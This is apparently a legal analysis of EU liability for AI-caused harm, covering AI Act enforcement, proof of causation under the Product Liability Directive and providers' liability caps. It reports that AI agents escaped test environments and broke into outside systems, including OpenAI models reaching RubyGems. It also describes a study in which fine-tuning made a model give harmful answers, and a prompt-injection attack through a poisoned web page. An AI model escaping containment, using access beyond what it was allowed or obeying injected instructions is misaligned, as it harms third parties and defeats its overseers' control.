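The AI Office gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two groups. The first concerned safety, security, external evaluations and post-release monitoring. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate training summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

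The requests followed incidents in which AI agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

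By early December, the Commission had apparently announced no formal investigation, finding of breach or fine against a model provider. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said in October that the EU was "investigating" both companies, but it was describing a request for information, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) makes clear. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) explains that such requests come before any formal investigation. In November, Virkkunen still spoke of opening investigations only as a possibility.

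*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners ask EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

The closest thing to a finding of breach is the Commission's admission, reported by Soares, that OpenAI had not filed a required report about an incident in May. In that incident, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Virkkunen later told Portuguese journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic did report incidents, though those may not include this one. Even if OpenAI broke the rule, an injured person would struggle to use the breach in a claim, because the report would have gone to a regulator and would have prevented harm only if the regulator had acted in time.

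News reports also give different maximum fines. The maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover applies to prohibited practices, such as the ban on sexual images. For model providers, the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the limit at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the fine.

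### Would a Commission decision help a claimant?

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model provider only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. A claimant could therefore use a fining decision as evidence of both the breach and the company's intent or negligence, both of which would be hard to prove from outside the company.

The decision would not necessarily bind the court. EU competition law expressly forbids national courts from contradicting a Commission decision, and the AI Act has no equivalent rule. But a national court cannot itself declare a Commission decision invalid. If it doubted the decision, it would have to ask the Court of Justice, so most judges would probably accept the finding of breach. The claimant would still have to prove her damage, the causal link and, in Germany or the Netherlands, that the rule was meant to protect her.

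An order to withdraw or recall a model could help a PLD claimant even if the provider is not fined, because courts must consider safety interventions by public authorities when deciding whether a product is defective. A request for information does not prove a breach, since the Commission sends one to find out whether a provider complies.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* notes that the Commission has exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the duties for models. Providers might therefore argue that a civil court should not decide whether they broke Articles 53 and 55 before the Commission does. But that exclusivity is better understood as preventing national regulators from interfering. *Muñoz* shows that public enforcement does not by itself rule out private claims, and recital 9 of the AI Act leaves existing rights to compensation unaffected.

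Waiting for a Commission decision is also risky because of the PLD's three-year time limit. In competition cases, the time limit stops running while an authority investigates, but the AI Act has no such rule. If the Commission opened an investigation in 2027 and decided in 2031, a victim who had waited could be too late to sue.

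## How can a victim prove that the model caused the harm?

A victim has to connect a company's mistake to her injury through several steps, and different people hold the evidence for each. In an ordinary negligence claim, she may fail at the first step because she can't show that more careful work would have prevented the answer she received. The PLD is more helpful because a court can presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but too complex to prove. She still has to show what the app told her, and a model provider has more ways to contest the presumptions than the start-up.

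### The chain from mistake to injury

The medication case has five links:

| Link | Evidence | Who holds it | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's breach or the model's defect | Training and test records, error rates, complaints | Model provider | A proper test would have changed nothing |
| The model's output | The exact question, answer and model version | Model provider and start-up | Nobody kept a copy |
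| The start-up's system | Instructions, retrieved documents, filters, fine-tuning data | Start-up | The start-up's own work caused the error |
| The user's act | Chat history, her testimony | User | She would have taken the tablets anyway |
| The damage | Blood tests, hospital records | Hospital and user | Another illness explains the symptoms |

Skipping a safety test doesn't in itself change a model's answers, so a victim who sues for negligence over a skipped test would have to show that the test would have revealed the problem, that the provider would then have fixed it, and that the fix would have prevented the harmful answer. The best evidence would be the provider's internal records, such as the results of an earlier test that found similar mistakes. A later version of the model that answers correctly would also help, because it would show that a fix was possible.

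German negligence law makes fault easier to establish. In a 1968 case about a vaccine that killed a farmer's chickens, the Federal Court of Justice required the manufacturer to disprove its own fault once the claimant had proved that a defective product caused the damage. But the user would still have to prove the defect and the causal link.

A victim can most easily prove what the model produced with a screenshot. The company may also have logs, but companies often delete them after a fixed period. According to the recitals of the Product Liability Directive, as published by the Council of the EU, a court should presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires. Few chatbot users will benefit from this presumption soon, because the AI Act requires automatic logging only for high-risk systems, and lawmakers have delayed those rules.

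The screenshot shows only what the app displayed. Suppose the model warned her about the combination, but the start-up's software cut the warning when it shortened the answer. In that case, the model worked properly, and only the start-up is to blame. To sue the American company, she needs the model's original answer and everything the start-up sent to the model along with her question.

It is harder to reconstruct what the user would have done if she had been warned. She asked whether the tablets were safe together, which suggests that a warning would have stopped her. The companies might reply that her doctor had already told her to take both, or that another chatbot had warned her and she ignored it. Under the PLD, they too can ask the court to order the other side to disclose relevant evidence, so she may have to hand over her conversations with other chatbots.

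AI makes little difference to proving the last causal link in this case, because doctors can test for a known drug interaction. It would be much harder to prove that weeks of conversation with a chatbot caused someone's depression, since an existing illness or a family crisis could also have caused it.

### How sure must a court be?

In Germany, a fact counts as proven only if the judge is fully convinced of it. The judge must be certain enough to silence reasonable doubts, though not absolutely certain. Cross Channel Lawyers' *Standard of proof in German civil litigation* describes this as a somewhat higher threshold than the "balance of probabilities" in common-law countries, where a claimant wins if her account is more likely true than not. Ireland is the main EU example of that lower standard.

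German law sets a lower standard of proof for the amount of a loss than for the cause of the injury. The user would need full proof that the app's answer led to her poisoning, but could meet the lower standard in showing how much income she lost while in hospital.

Judges may be less demanding in practice. *The civil standard of proof* (Schweizer, 2013) estimated that people in Switzerland, where the law also requires full conviction, find a claim proven at a probability of about 63%. Members of the courts and the general public did not differ. The paper concluded that Swiss judges apply a standard close to the common-law one. German judges may behave differently, and a lawyer can hardly ask a court to ignore the official standard because of a Swiss study.

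Claimants can also prove causation without a scientific explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-621/15* (2017) concerned a man who developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination. There was no scientific consensus that the vaccine could cause the disease. The Court held that causation could be proven by serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the short time between the vaccination and the disease, the lack of any personal or family history of it, and a significant number of similar reports. But it barred national courts from treating causation as automatically proven whenever certain facts are present. The app user could use similar evidence if she fell ill within hours and other people had reported the same wrong answer.

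### What a probability proves

Suppose, in an invented example, that a properly tested model would give harmful answers to 1 in 100 questions about combining medicines, but the American company skipped the test and its model gives them to 4 in 100. One of every four harmful answers would have happened anyway, so the chance that the breach caused a given harmful answer is (4 − 1) / 4, or 75%.

If the breach raises the rate only from 1.5 to 2 in 100, the chance is (2 − 1.5) / 2, or 25%. The chance exceeds 50% only if the breach more than doubles the rate.

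| Standard | Rate rises from 1 to 4 (75%) | Rate rises from 1.5 to 2 (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | Proven | Not proven |
| Germany's full conviction | Probably not proven by the figures alone | Not proven |
| A 63% threshold, as Schweizer estimated | Proven | Not proven |

The same company could therefore owe full compensation in Dublin and nothing in Munich. In the 25% case, it would owe nothing in either city, even though its breach caused a quarter of the harmful answers.

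Some courts avoid this all-or-nothing result. In 2006 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made an employer pay 55% of the damages of a worker with lung cancer. The employer had exposed him to asbestos, but he had also smoked, and there was a 55% chance that asbestos had caused the disease. The Supreme Court has since urged caution in using this approach. If a Dutch court applied it to the app, the user might recover a quarter of her loss in the 25% case.

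The percentages describe an average answer, so other evidence can change them. If the tested version also gives the dangerous answer to her exact question, the missing test probably made no difference to her. If the tested version gives the right answer every time, her case is much stronger than 75%.

The rates are also uncertain. If an expert puts 100 questions to each version and gets one harmful answer from the properly tested version and four from the released one, the difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions each, and 10 and 40 harmful answers, the usual statistical approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 50% to 87% for the share of the released version's harmful answers that proper testing would have prevented. Uncertainty of this kind is easier to reduce for language models than for medicines, because an expert can put thousands more questions to a model at little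 cost. It is harder to find a properly tested version to compare, since the company may never have made one.

### Disclosure under the PLD

Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets a claimant obtain evidence from the company she is suing. As under the AILD, she must first show that her claim is plausible. A screenshot, her hospital records and a package leaflet that warns against the combination should be enough.

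The company must then hand over the relevant evidence at its disposal, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can order it to present the evidence in an understandable form. The company may also have to create documents by compiling or classifying what it has, such as a list of the model's past answers about these two medicines. The user could not demand all the training data, because the recitals rule out non-specific searches. Article 9 probably would not allow a court to make the company run new experiments either, since the recital refers to "available evidence". The user would have to rely on national rules about court experts to get such experiments.

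Article 9 applies only to the defendant. If the user sues the start-up alone, the start-up can't disclose test records it has never seen, and the court can't hold that against the start-up. The PLD leaves disclosure by other companies to national law. Germany now allows such disclosure, but elsewhere the user may have to sue the American company as well to get its records. Suing a second company carries a financial risk in countries such as Germany, where the losing side normally pays the winner's legal costs.

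### Presumptions for complex cases

Disclosure may not be enough to explain why a large language model gave a particular answer. Under Article 10(4), the court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them and shows that they are likely.

The Council of the EU's text gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and counts a causal link as complex if proving it would require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that proving the link is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove that it is. As under the AI Liability Directive (AILD), the claimant also does not have to explain the system's characteristics. The company can contest the claimed difficulty and rebut the presumption.

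Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor at the University of Vienna, told Bertuzzi that the provision was a "loose cannon" because nobody could easily predict how national courts would apply it. Its effect depends largely on the word "likely", which the recital contrasts with national standards that often require a high degree of probability. The word must therefore mean something less than full conviction in Germany. It may make little difference in Ireland, because a claimant already wins if her account is more likely than not.

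The invented figures have a different effect under the PLD. If the defect is the model's tendency to give dangerous answers about medicines, every such answer results from the defect, and it doesn't matter how many of them a test would have prevented. The American company would reply that the public has to expect some mistakes, say 1 in 100, and that only mistakes above that rate result from a defect. If a court agreed, the calculation would matter again, but with a lower threshold. The PLD gives no figure, but a 75% chance is clearly likely and a 25% chance probably is not.

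Two simpler presumptions in Article 10 could also help. First, a court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recital's example is an exploding glass bottle. An app that suddenly recommends a hundred tablets might qualify, but a wrong answer that sounds reasonable probably would not. Second, once the user has established a defect, a court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Poisoning is an expected result of a false statement that two medicines are safe together. This presumption would cover the user's decision to take the tablets, which lies between the defect and the damage, but the start-up could rebut it by proving that she took them before she read the answer.

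### Do the presumptions work against the model provider?

The liability rules do reach the American company, but less easily than they reach the start-up. The start-up is liable for the whole app, so the user only has to show that the app was probably defective, whichever part failed. The American company is liable as the maker of a component, so she must also show that the model was defective and that it made the app defective.

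Article 10 does not expressly mention that additional step. It allows a court to presume that "the product" is defective and that the defect caused the damage. The user can answer that the model is software and therefore itself a product, so the court can presume that the model was defective and that the defect caused her injury. This seems the better reading, because the complexity presumption would otherwise fail in the cases where the technology is hardest to understand.

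A presumption against the app still shouldn't count automatically against the model. If the start-up refuses to disclose its instructions, a court can presume that the app is defective, but the refusal isn't evidence about the American company's work. The user needs a separate reason to think the model was probably at fault, such as an expert's finding that it gives the same dangerous answer without the start-up's instructions.

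### Where the AILD would have helped

The AILD's presumption stopped at the AI system's output. In the medication case, it would have covered the first three links, from the American company's skipped test to the answer on the user's screen. The user would have had to prove the last two, her own act and the damage.

EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* (2022) shows that the proposal otherwise left national standards of proof alone. A German court would therefore have had to be fully convinced of those last two links. For the first link, it would only have had to be "reasonably likely" that the fault had influenced the output. The 75% case would have met this test. The 25% case might have too, but the company could then have used the same figures to rebut the presumption, because there was a 75% chance that the answer would have been wrong anyway.

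*Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?* (Noto La Diega and Bezerra, 2024) argues that the AILD's help with proof was insufficient because large language models behave unpredictably. It favours moving towards strict liability, under which victims would not have had to argue about the skipped test but would still have had to prove that the output harmed them.

For physical injuries, the Product Liability Directive (PLD) now gives victims more help with proof than the proposed AI Liability Directive (AILD) would have, because its presumptions can cover the causal link to the damage itself. The AILD's withdrawal matters more to people whose losses the PLD doesn't cover, such as a customer whose insurance a chatbot cancelled, because they now can't use either directive's presumptions.

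### Can experts trace an answer to its cause?

In the most useful experiment, an expert puts the user's question to the system many times, changing one part of the system at a time. Suppose, in another invented example, that the complete app gives the dangerous answer in 400 of 1,000 runs. It does so in 390 runs without the start-up's instructions, but in only 5 without one outdated page from the start-up's drug database. The outdated page is then almost certainly the cause, and the American company has a good defence.

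The expert needs the same version of the model, and repeating the victim's question once proves little. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with its random choices switched off and got 80 different answers, because the server's calculations varied slightly with the number of other requests it was handling. After they rewrote part of the software, all 1,000 answers were identical. Providers could therefore make answers reproducible, but this would help a victim only if the provider was already using such software when she asked her question.

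An expert can also compare a fine-tuned model with the original, if the original is still available, to check whether fine-tuning changed its answers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The new version gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original almost never did. Some answers in their experiments contained dangerous advice about medication. A start-up that fine-tunes a model on customer-service chats therefore can't assume that the model's medical advice is unchanged.

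Tracing an answer to the original training data is much harder. *OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) of training text within seconds for passages that match a model's output word for word. Liu and colleagues warned that a match does not show that the passage caused the output. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for LLM Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2025) estimated which passages had influenced a model's answers about facts, and found that these were often not the passages that stated the fact. So even if an expert finds a website in the training data that makes the same mistake about the two medicines, that website may have had little to do with the answer.

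An exact match is more convincing when the text is long. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI liable for infringing copyright in the lyrics of nine German songs. The court compared the lyrics with the model's outputs and found the texts too long and complex to match by coincidence. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than the users, who had typed only simple prompts. A false sentence about medicines is usually too short and ordinary for a court to rule out coincidence in the same way.

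Other researchers look inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, maps some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. For example, the model can invent facts when recognising a name suppresses its usual tendency to decline to answer. Such evidence might show that a dangerous answer came from a general weakness in the model rather than from the start-up's instructions. But the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and it requires access to the model's weights. Judges should be careful with it for now, especially if the only people who can apply it work for the defendant.

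### Several possible causes

Even good experiments may not show which of two companies caused the harm. Suppose the American company carelessly trained its model on unreliable medical websites, the start-up carelessly used an outdated database, and either mistake could have produced the answer. Section 830 of the German Civil Code makes both companies liable if each acted wrongfully, one of them certainly caused the harm, and nobody can establish which. Dutch law has a similar rule.

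The rule doesn't help if the answer might have been a mistake that reasonable care wouldn't have prevented. In the invented example, one harmful answer in four would have happened even with reasonable care, so the user can't show that somebody's wrongful act certainly caused hers. Model providers will often argue that the harmful answer might have been one of these mistakes.

A criminal can also contribute to the harm through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. Suppose a criminal hides an instruction on a web page about medicines, the app retrieves the page, and the model recommends a dangerous dose. Under the PLD, a third party's contribution doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability. That rule should apply here, because the recitals in the Council of the EU's text give the example of someone who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity.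 The user would still have to show that the weakness was a defect. That should be fairly easy if standard defences would have stopped the attack, and difficult if skilled attackers needed months to get past the defences.

A claim is harder to prove if someone used the model to commit a crime against the victim. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to poison his wife and follows its instructions. She survives and sues the model provider. The provider would argue that he could have found the same information in a textbook. She would need evidence that the model made a difference, such as conversations in which it corrected his mistakes. The police may have those conversations, but she might not get them until the criminal case is over. In a negligence claim, she would also have to show that the provider's duty of care included protecting her from someone else's deliberate crime.

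### What European courts have decided so far

No European court appears to have ordered a model provider to compensate someone for a physical injury that a model's output caused. The closest decisions are German injunctions against false statements. In those cases, the courts attributed the output to the company that offers the AI, but did not test most of the causal chain.

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court prohibited Google from repeating false claims about two publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had associated the publishers with subscription scams. The publishers proved the output with saved copies and emails from January, which was important because the summaries had changed by the time of the hearing.

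Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites. The court compared the summaries with the linked pages and found that none of the pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies in the summaries. It therefore treated the statements as Google's own, reasoning that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. It also rejected the argument that users could have checked the links. That ruling could help the app's user if a company tells her she should have checked the answer with a pharmacist.

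Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The theory is of limited use for a damages claim because the publishers did not have to prove fault or show that they had lost any customers. In interim proceedings, they also only had to make their facts credible, not fully convince the judge. Google had both developed the AI and offered it to the public, so the court did not have to separate the model from someone else's product. Security Management reports that Google announced an appeal.

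The Hamburg Regional Court had issued a similar interim order against xAI on 23 September 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. xAI's chatbot Grok had claimed that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money, which was untrue, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*. xAI both developed and operated Grok, so this case also involved no separate integrator.

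A case from Hamm is closer to the start-up's position. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) describes a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot falsely told customers that its two directors were medical specialists. The clinic's website had never made that claim, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court held the clinic responsible for the chatbot's answers, even if the clinic had programmed it only with correct data. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the legal questions were new.

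The Hamm case did not involve a claim against a model provider. If other courts follow its reasoning, victims will find it easier to sue the company whose name is on the chatbot and will have less reason to prove what went wrong inside the model. That company would then have to prove what went wrong if it wanted the model provider to share the cost.

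## Can model providers pass liability to their customers by contract?

A model provider can't use a contract to reduce what it owes an injured person under the PLD, but it can use one to leave most of the cost with the integrator. The contract can cap what the integrator can recover from the provider, or require the integrator to reimburse the provider for whatever the victim won. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all cap their liability to business customers at about a year's fees. A court applying German law would probably strike out such a cap in standard terms, but the three companies choose Irish or French law for their European customers.

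### What a contract can do to the victim

Under Article 15 of the PLD, no contract term can limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person. Even if the medication app's user accepted terms in which the start-up disclaims all responsibility for medical answers, she can still claim full compensation. Legal 500 concludes that software companies can no longer control this risk through their terms of service.

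The user never agreed to the contract between the start-up and the American company, so a liability cap in it doesn't bind her in a negligence claim either. A business that loses money is in a weaker position. If a pharmacy has to replace wrongly dispensed medicines because of the app, it has no claim under the PLD, and its contract with the start-up may limit what it can recover.

### What the providers' terms contain

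In May 2025 OpenAI published a services agreement that caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* (ConductAtlas, 2026), a page on a site that archives companies' terms. The page's automated summary indicates that the newer version keeps the cap and compulsory arbitration.

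Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain a similar cap, which expressly covers negligence and strict product liability. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates the terms to 17 June 2025 and shows them still in place in October 2026.

The French company Mistral's main commercial terms of 25 September 2026 cap both sides' liability at twelve months' payments (ConductAtlas, *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*). Mistral has separate terms, the *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), for models that customers obtain through cloud companies and resellers.

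| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic | Mistral, partner terms, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | Indemnities | Death or injury caused by negligence, fraud, some breaches of contract |
| Third-party claims the customer must cover | Claims related to its application, its content or a breach of the agreement | Claims related to inputs or a breach of the usage rules | Claims related to its products, its data or a breach of the terms |
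| Third-party claims the provider must cover | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Law and forum for customers in the EU | Irish law, arbitration | Irish law, arbitration in Dublin | French law and Paris courts under the main commercial terms |

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss, in this case what the other company has to pay a third party.

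All three providers also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* counts such clauses on 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks. They are ordinary in the software business, so they don't show that AI companies have planned specifically for the PLD.

The terms also make the customer responsible for checking the model's work. Anthropic requires its customers to warn users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. Mistral makes customers solely responsible for outputs if they switch off its filters. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. They also make customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf.

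These clauses can't defeat the user's PLD claim, but they could affect how the companies divide the compensation between them. If the start-up switched off a filter or left out a required warning, the American company would argue that the start-up should pay a larger share.

### Where providers accept liability

Providers accept more liability for copyright claims. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Google, IBM, Adobe and other companies offered customers protection against intellectual property claims over AI outputs, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Anthropic's indemnity covers claims about both its training data and the model's outputs, and the twelve-month cap doesn't apply to it.

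The exceptions are wide. OpenAI's indemnity for outputs doesn't apply if the customer modifies an output or uses it "in combination with products or services" that don't come from OpenAI. Read literally, this exception would exclude almost every app, because integrators combine a model with their own product. Anthropic also excludes combinations, but only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination, so its customers are better protected.

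The copyright indemnities show that providers can accept uncapped liability for a risk they control, for example through their choice of training data, when customers might otherwise refuse to buy. Providers also control how thoroughly they test their models for dangerous medical answers, but none of the three offers a comparable indemnity for injuries.

### Who pays after the victim?

If both companies are liable, Article 12 of the PLD makes them jointly and severally liable, so the user can demand the full sum from either. The one that pays can then seek recourse from the other.

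Section 426 of the German Civil Code divides liability equally between the companies by default, but courts adjust the shares according to how much each company contributed to the damage. German law would normally govern this division if it governed the start-up's liability to the users. The law chosen in the contract would determine whether the American company can rely on its liability cap.

The start-up might also find its case easier to prove. When one debtor pays, Section 426 transfers the victim's claim to that debtor, to the extent that it is entitled to recourse. The start-up could then argue that, like a health insurer that takes over a patient's claim, it may use the PLD's disclosure rules and presumptions. It probably couldn't escape the cap this way, because Article 15 protects the injured person, not a company that later acquires her claim.

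### A bill of €900,000

Suppose the app gives several users the same dangerous answer and the start-up pays them €900,000. An arbitrator finds the model 70% responsible. The start-up paid the American company €20,000 in fees that year, and the contract caps each side's liability at that amount.

Without the cap, the start-up would recover 70% of €900,000, or €630,000, and bear €270,000 itself. With the cap, it recovers €20,000 and bears €880,000, about 98% of the total, although its share of the responsibility is 30%.

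A mutual cap also makes the result depend on whom the users sue:

| Contract | Users sue the start-up | Users sue the American company |
|---|---|---|
| No terms on liability | Start-up bears €270,000, American company €630,000 | The same |
| Mutual cap, no indemnity applies | Start-up bears €880,000, American company €20,000 | Start-up bears €20,000, American company €880,000 |
| Mutual cap, and the start-up must cover claims over its app | Start-up bears €880,000, American company €20,000 | Start-up bears €900,000 |

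The last row resembles OpenAI's 2025 agreement. The cap doesn't apply to the customer's indemnity, so the American company could recover from the customer everything the users won from it, even though its model was mostly to blame. This indemnity protects a provider more than the cap does.

Anthropic's indemnity is narrower. It covers claims "related to" inputs, which include the questions that users type. Anthropic could argue that a claim over a wrong answer relates to the question. The start-up would reply that the clause concerns inputs that themselves cause trouble, such as stolen personal data. The start-up's reading is more natural, because almost any claim would qualify under Anthropic's. The indemnity also excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own violations of law.

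The start-up could challenge OpenAI's cap in two ways. The 2025 cap applies to liability "under the Agreement", and the start-up could argue that its right of recourse comes from the law of joint debts. It could also try to prove gross negligence, which Irish courts have understood as falling short of the required standard of care by a significant margin, so an ordinary testing mistake wouldn't be enough. Anthropic's wording leaves less room for either argument, because it covers damages "related to" the terms whatever the legal basis and has no express exception for gross negligence.

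Under Mistral's partner terms, the start-up could argue that the exception for death and injury lifts the cap. It would have to prove that Mistral's negligence caused the injuries, although the users didn't need to prove negligence to win under the PLD. Mistral could still invoke the promise to cover claims over the start-up's products, and the terms don't clearly settle which clause prevails.

The start-up might not even get its €20,000, because the American company could argue that compensation paid to users is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes altogether. But the start-up has a good answer, since injuries to users are a direct and predictable result of a model that gives dangerous advice about medicines.

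### Can an integrator waive recourse against a large provider?

Under Article 12(2) of the PLD, a manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product has no right of recourse against that company if it agreed to waive that right and the company was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff, and its annual turnover or balance sheet total is no more than €10 million.

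A 20-person company that fine-tunes a model for medical questions could therefore sell it to a hospital software group and get a binding waiver. The waiver would still protect the company over that version of the model if the company later grew. A large provider can't qualify by selling through a small Irish subsidiary, because the test counts linked companies together.

Large providers might still ask for waivers, and Bertuzzi wrote that it was too early to know whether they would become an industry standard. An integrator could argue that these waivers are invalid, because Article 12(2) would be unnecessary if any software maker could obtain one.

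On the better reading, the PLD leaves waivers in favour of large providers to national law. Article 14 refers recourse to national law without setting a minimum, and Article 15 protects only the injured person. Article 12(2) still has a purpose on this reading, because it makes waivers for small companies effective in every member state, even where national law might otherwise invalidate them, and it gives no such guarantee to a waiver in favour of a large provider such as OpenAI.

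### Would a court strike out the cap?

German law controls standard terms between businesses more strictly than most legal systems do. Section 307 of the Civil Code invalidates a term that unreasonably disadvantages the other party. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice held that a blanket exclusion covering personal injury and gross negligence was invalid between businesses as well as against consumers. A company can limit its liability for ordinary negligence, but if it breaks an essential duty it must still cover the damage that is typical and foreseeable for such a contract.

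A cap of €20,000 would probably fail this test for a model sold for use in a medical app, because one serious injury can cost far more. Courts also don't trim an invalid clause to what the law allows, so adding "to the maximum extent permitted by law" doesn't normally save it. If the cap failed, the start-up in the invented example could recover the full €630,000. The American company could avoid this review by genuinely negotiating the clause, but German courts rarely accept that a company did so if it only offered to discuss its terms.

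However, German law usually won't apply, because EU rules let businesses choose the law that governs their contract. An exception covers contracts that are otherwise connected with only one country, but it doesn't apply to a German start-up that buys from OpenAI or Anthropic, because the seller is an Irish company. German courts also don't generally apply Germany's rules on standard business terms to contracts under foreign law, and disputes over these contracts would normally go to arbitration anyway.

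Irish law has no comparable general fairness test for limits on liability in service contracts between businesses, but courts interpret unclear exclusions against the company that drafted them. Anthropic has anticipated this with a clause under which neither party counts as the drafter.

French law gives Mistral's customers more protection. A court can disregard a non-negotiable standard term that creates a significant imbalance, or one that deprives a party's essential obligation of its substance. A cap on liability also doesn't protect a company that was grossly negligent. But in 2010 France's highest civil court upheld a cap in a software contract between Oracle and the car-parts maker Faurecia, noting that the amount wasn't derisory, the agreed prices reflected how the parties shared the risk, and Oracle had given a 49% discount. A start-up that accepted Mistral's standard terms online,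 without a discount, would have a better case than Faurecia.

### The AI Act and the Data Act

The AI Act requires companies along the chain to cooperate but doesn't decide who pays for harm. Under Article 25, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Lawmakers have delayed this duty along with other high-risk rules. The AI Office may recommend voluntary template terms for these agreements. Such terms could help an integrator obtain test results that it might later use in a recourse claim, but wouldn't by themselves remove a contractual cap on liability.

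A contract can also reduce a provider's duty to cooperate. If an employer turns a general-purpose chatbot into a high-risk recruitment tool, the chatbot's original provider must normally give the employer information and help. But the provider doesn't have to hand over documentation if it had clearly prohibited customers from turning its system into a high-risk one, even if the employer ignored the ban.

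A model provider can use contracts to pass the cost of civil claims on to its customers, which weakens its financial reason to do more than the AI Act requires. But it remains responsible for its own duties under the Act, and the Commission can fine it whatever its customers have signed. Noto La Diega and Bezerra are therefore only partly right to warn that AI companies can easily bypass the Act's preventive approach by shifting liability through contracts.

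Article 13 of the Data Act, an EU regulation on access to data, makes some unfair terms between businesses non-binding, including limits on liability for gross negligence, whether the contract is under Irish, French or German law. It covers only terms about access to data, its use, and liability for breaking data-related obligations. The start-up could rely on it if the American company misused its confidential customer data and then invoked the cap. It couldn't rely on it for a claim over a dangerous answer about medicines, because the American company's mistake was to supply a defective model.

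The start-up must also have tried and failed to negotiate the term. Clicking "I agree" isn't enough, which excludes many small customers who assume negotiation is pointless.

### Should companies be free to divide the cost?

The argument for letting companies shift liability by contract is that the integrator chooses how the model is used. In the invented example, the American company sells the same model to a birthday-poem app and a medication app, and only the start-up behind the medication app knows what its users ask and can have a pharmacist test the answers. The American company's €630,000 share is more than 31 years of the start-up's fees. If providers had to bear such losses, they would raise prices or refuse medical customers.

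However, prices reflect this risk only roughly. Anthropic charges its public list prices unless the parties agree otherwise, so two customers with the same usage normally pay the same even if one sells poems and the other medical advice. A liability cap keeps the poem app from subsidising the medication app, but the start-up doesn't get a lower price for accepting more risk.

Customers also differ in bargaining power. A large bank may be able to negotiate, and under OpenAI's 2025 agreement an individually agreed order form takes priority over the standard text. A three-person start-up is unlikely to get the same treatment. Until September 2026, Mistral's customers could object to a material change in the commercial terms and keep the old ones for up to 12 months. ConductAtlas reports that for most changes they can now only accept the new terms or stop using the service. Bertuzzi expected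 small companies to end up paying for defects that large suppliers caused.

Letting companies allocate liability by contract is easiest to defend when both negotiated the terms and the integrator could test for the danger. It is hardest to defend when the provider knew about a weakness from its own tests and didn't tell its customers, because the start-up could neither price that risk nor reduce it. A ban on restricting recourse, one of Hacker's 2024 options, would help the start-up in both situations, while a rule limited to gross negligence and concealed defects would not affect ordinary commercial bargains.

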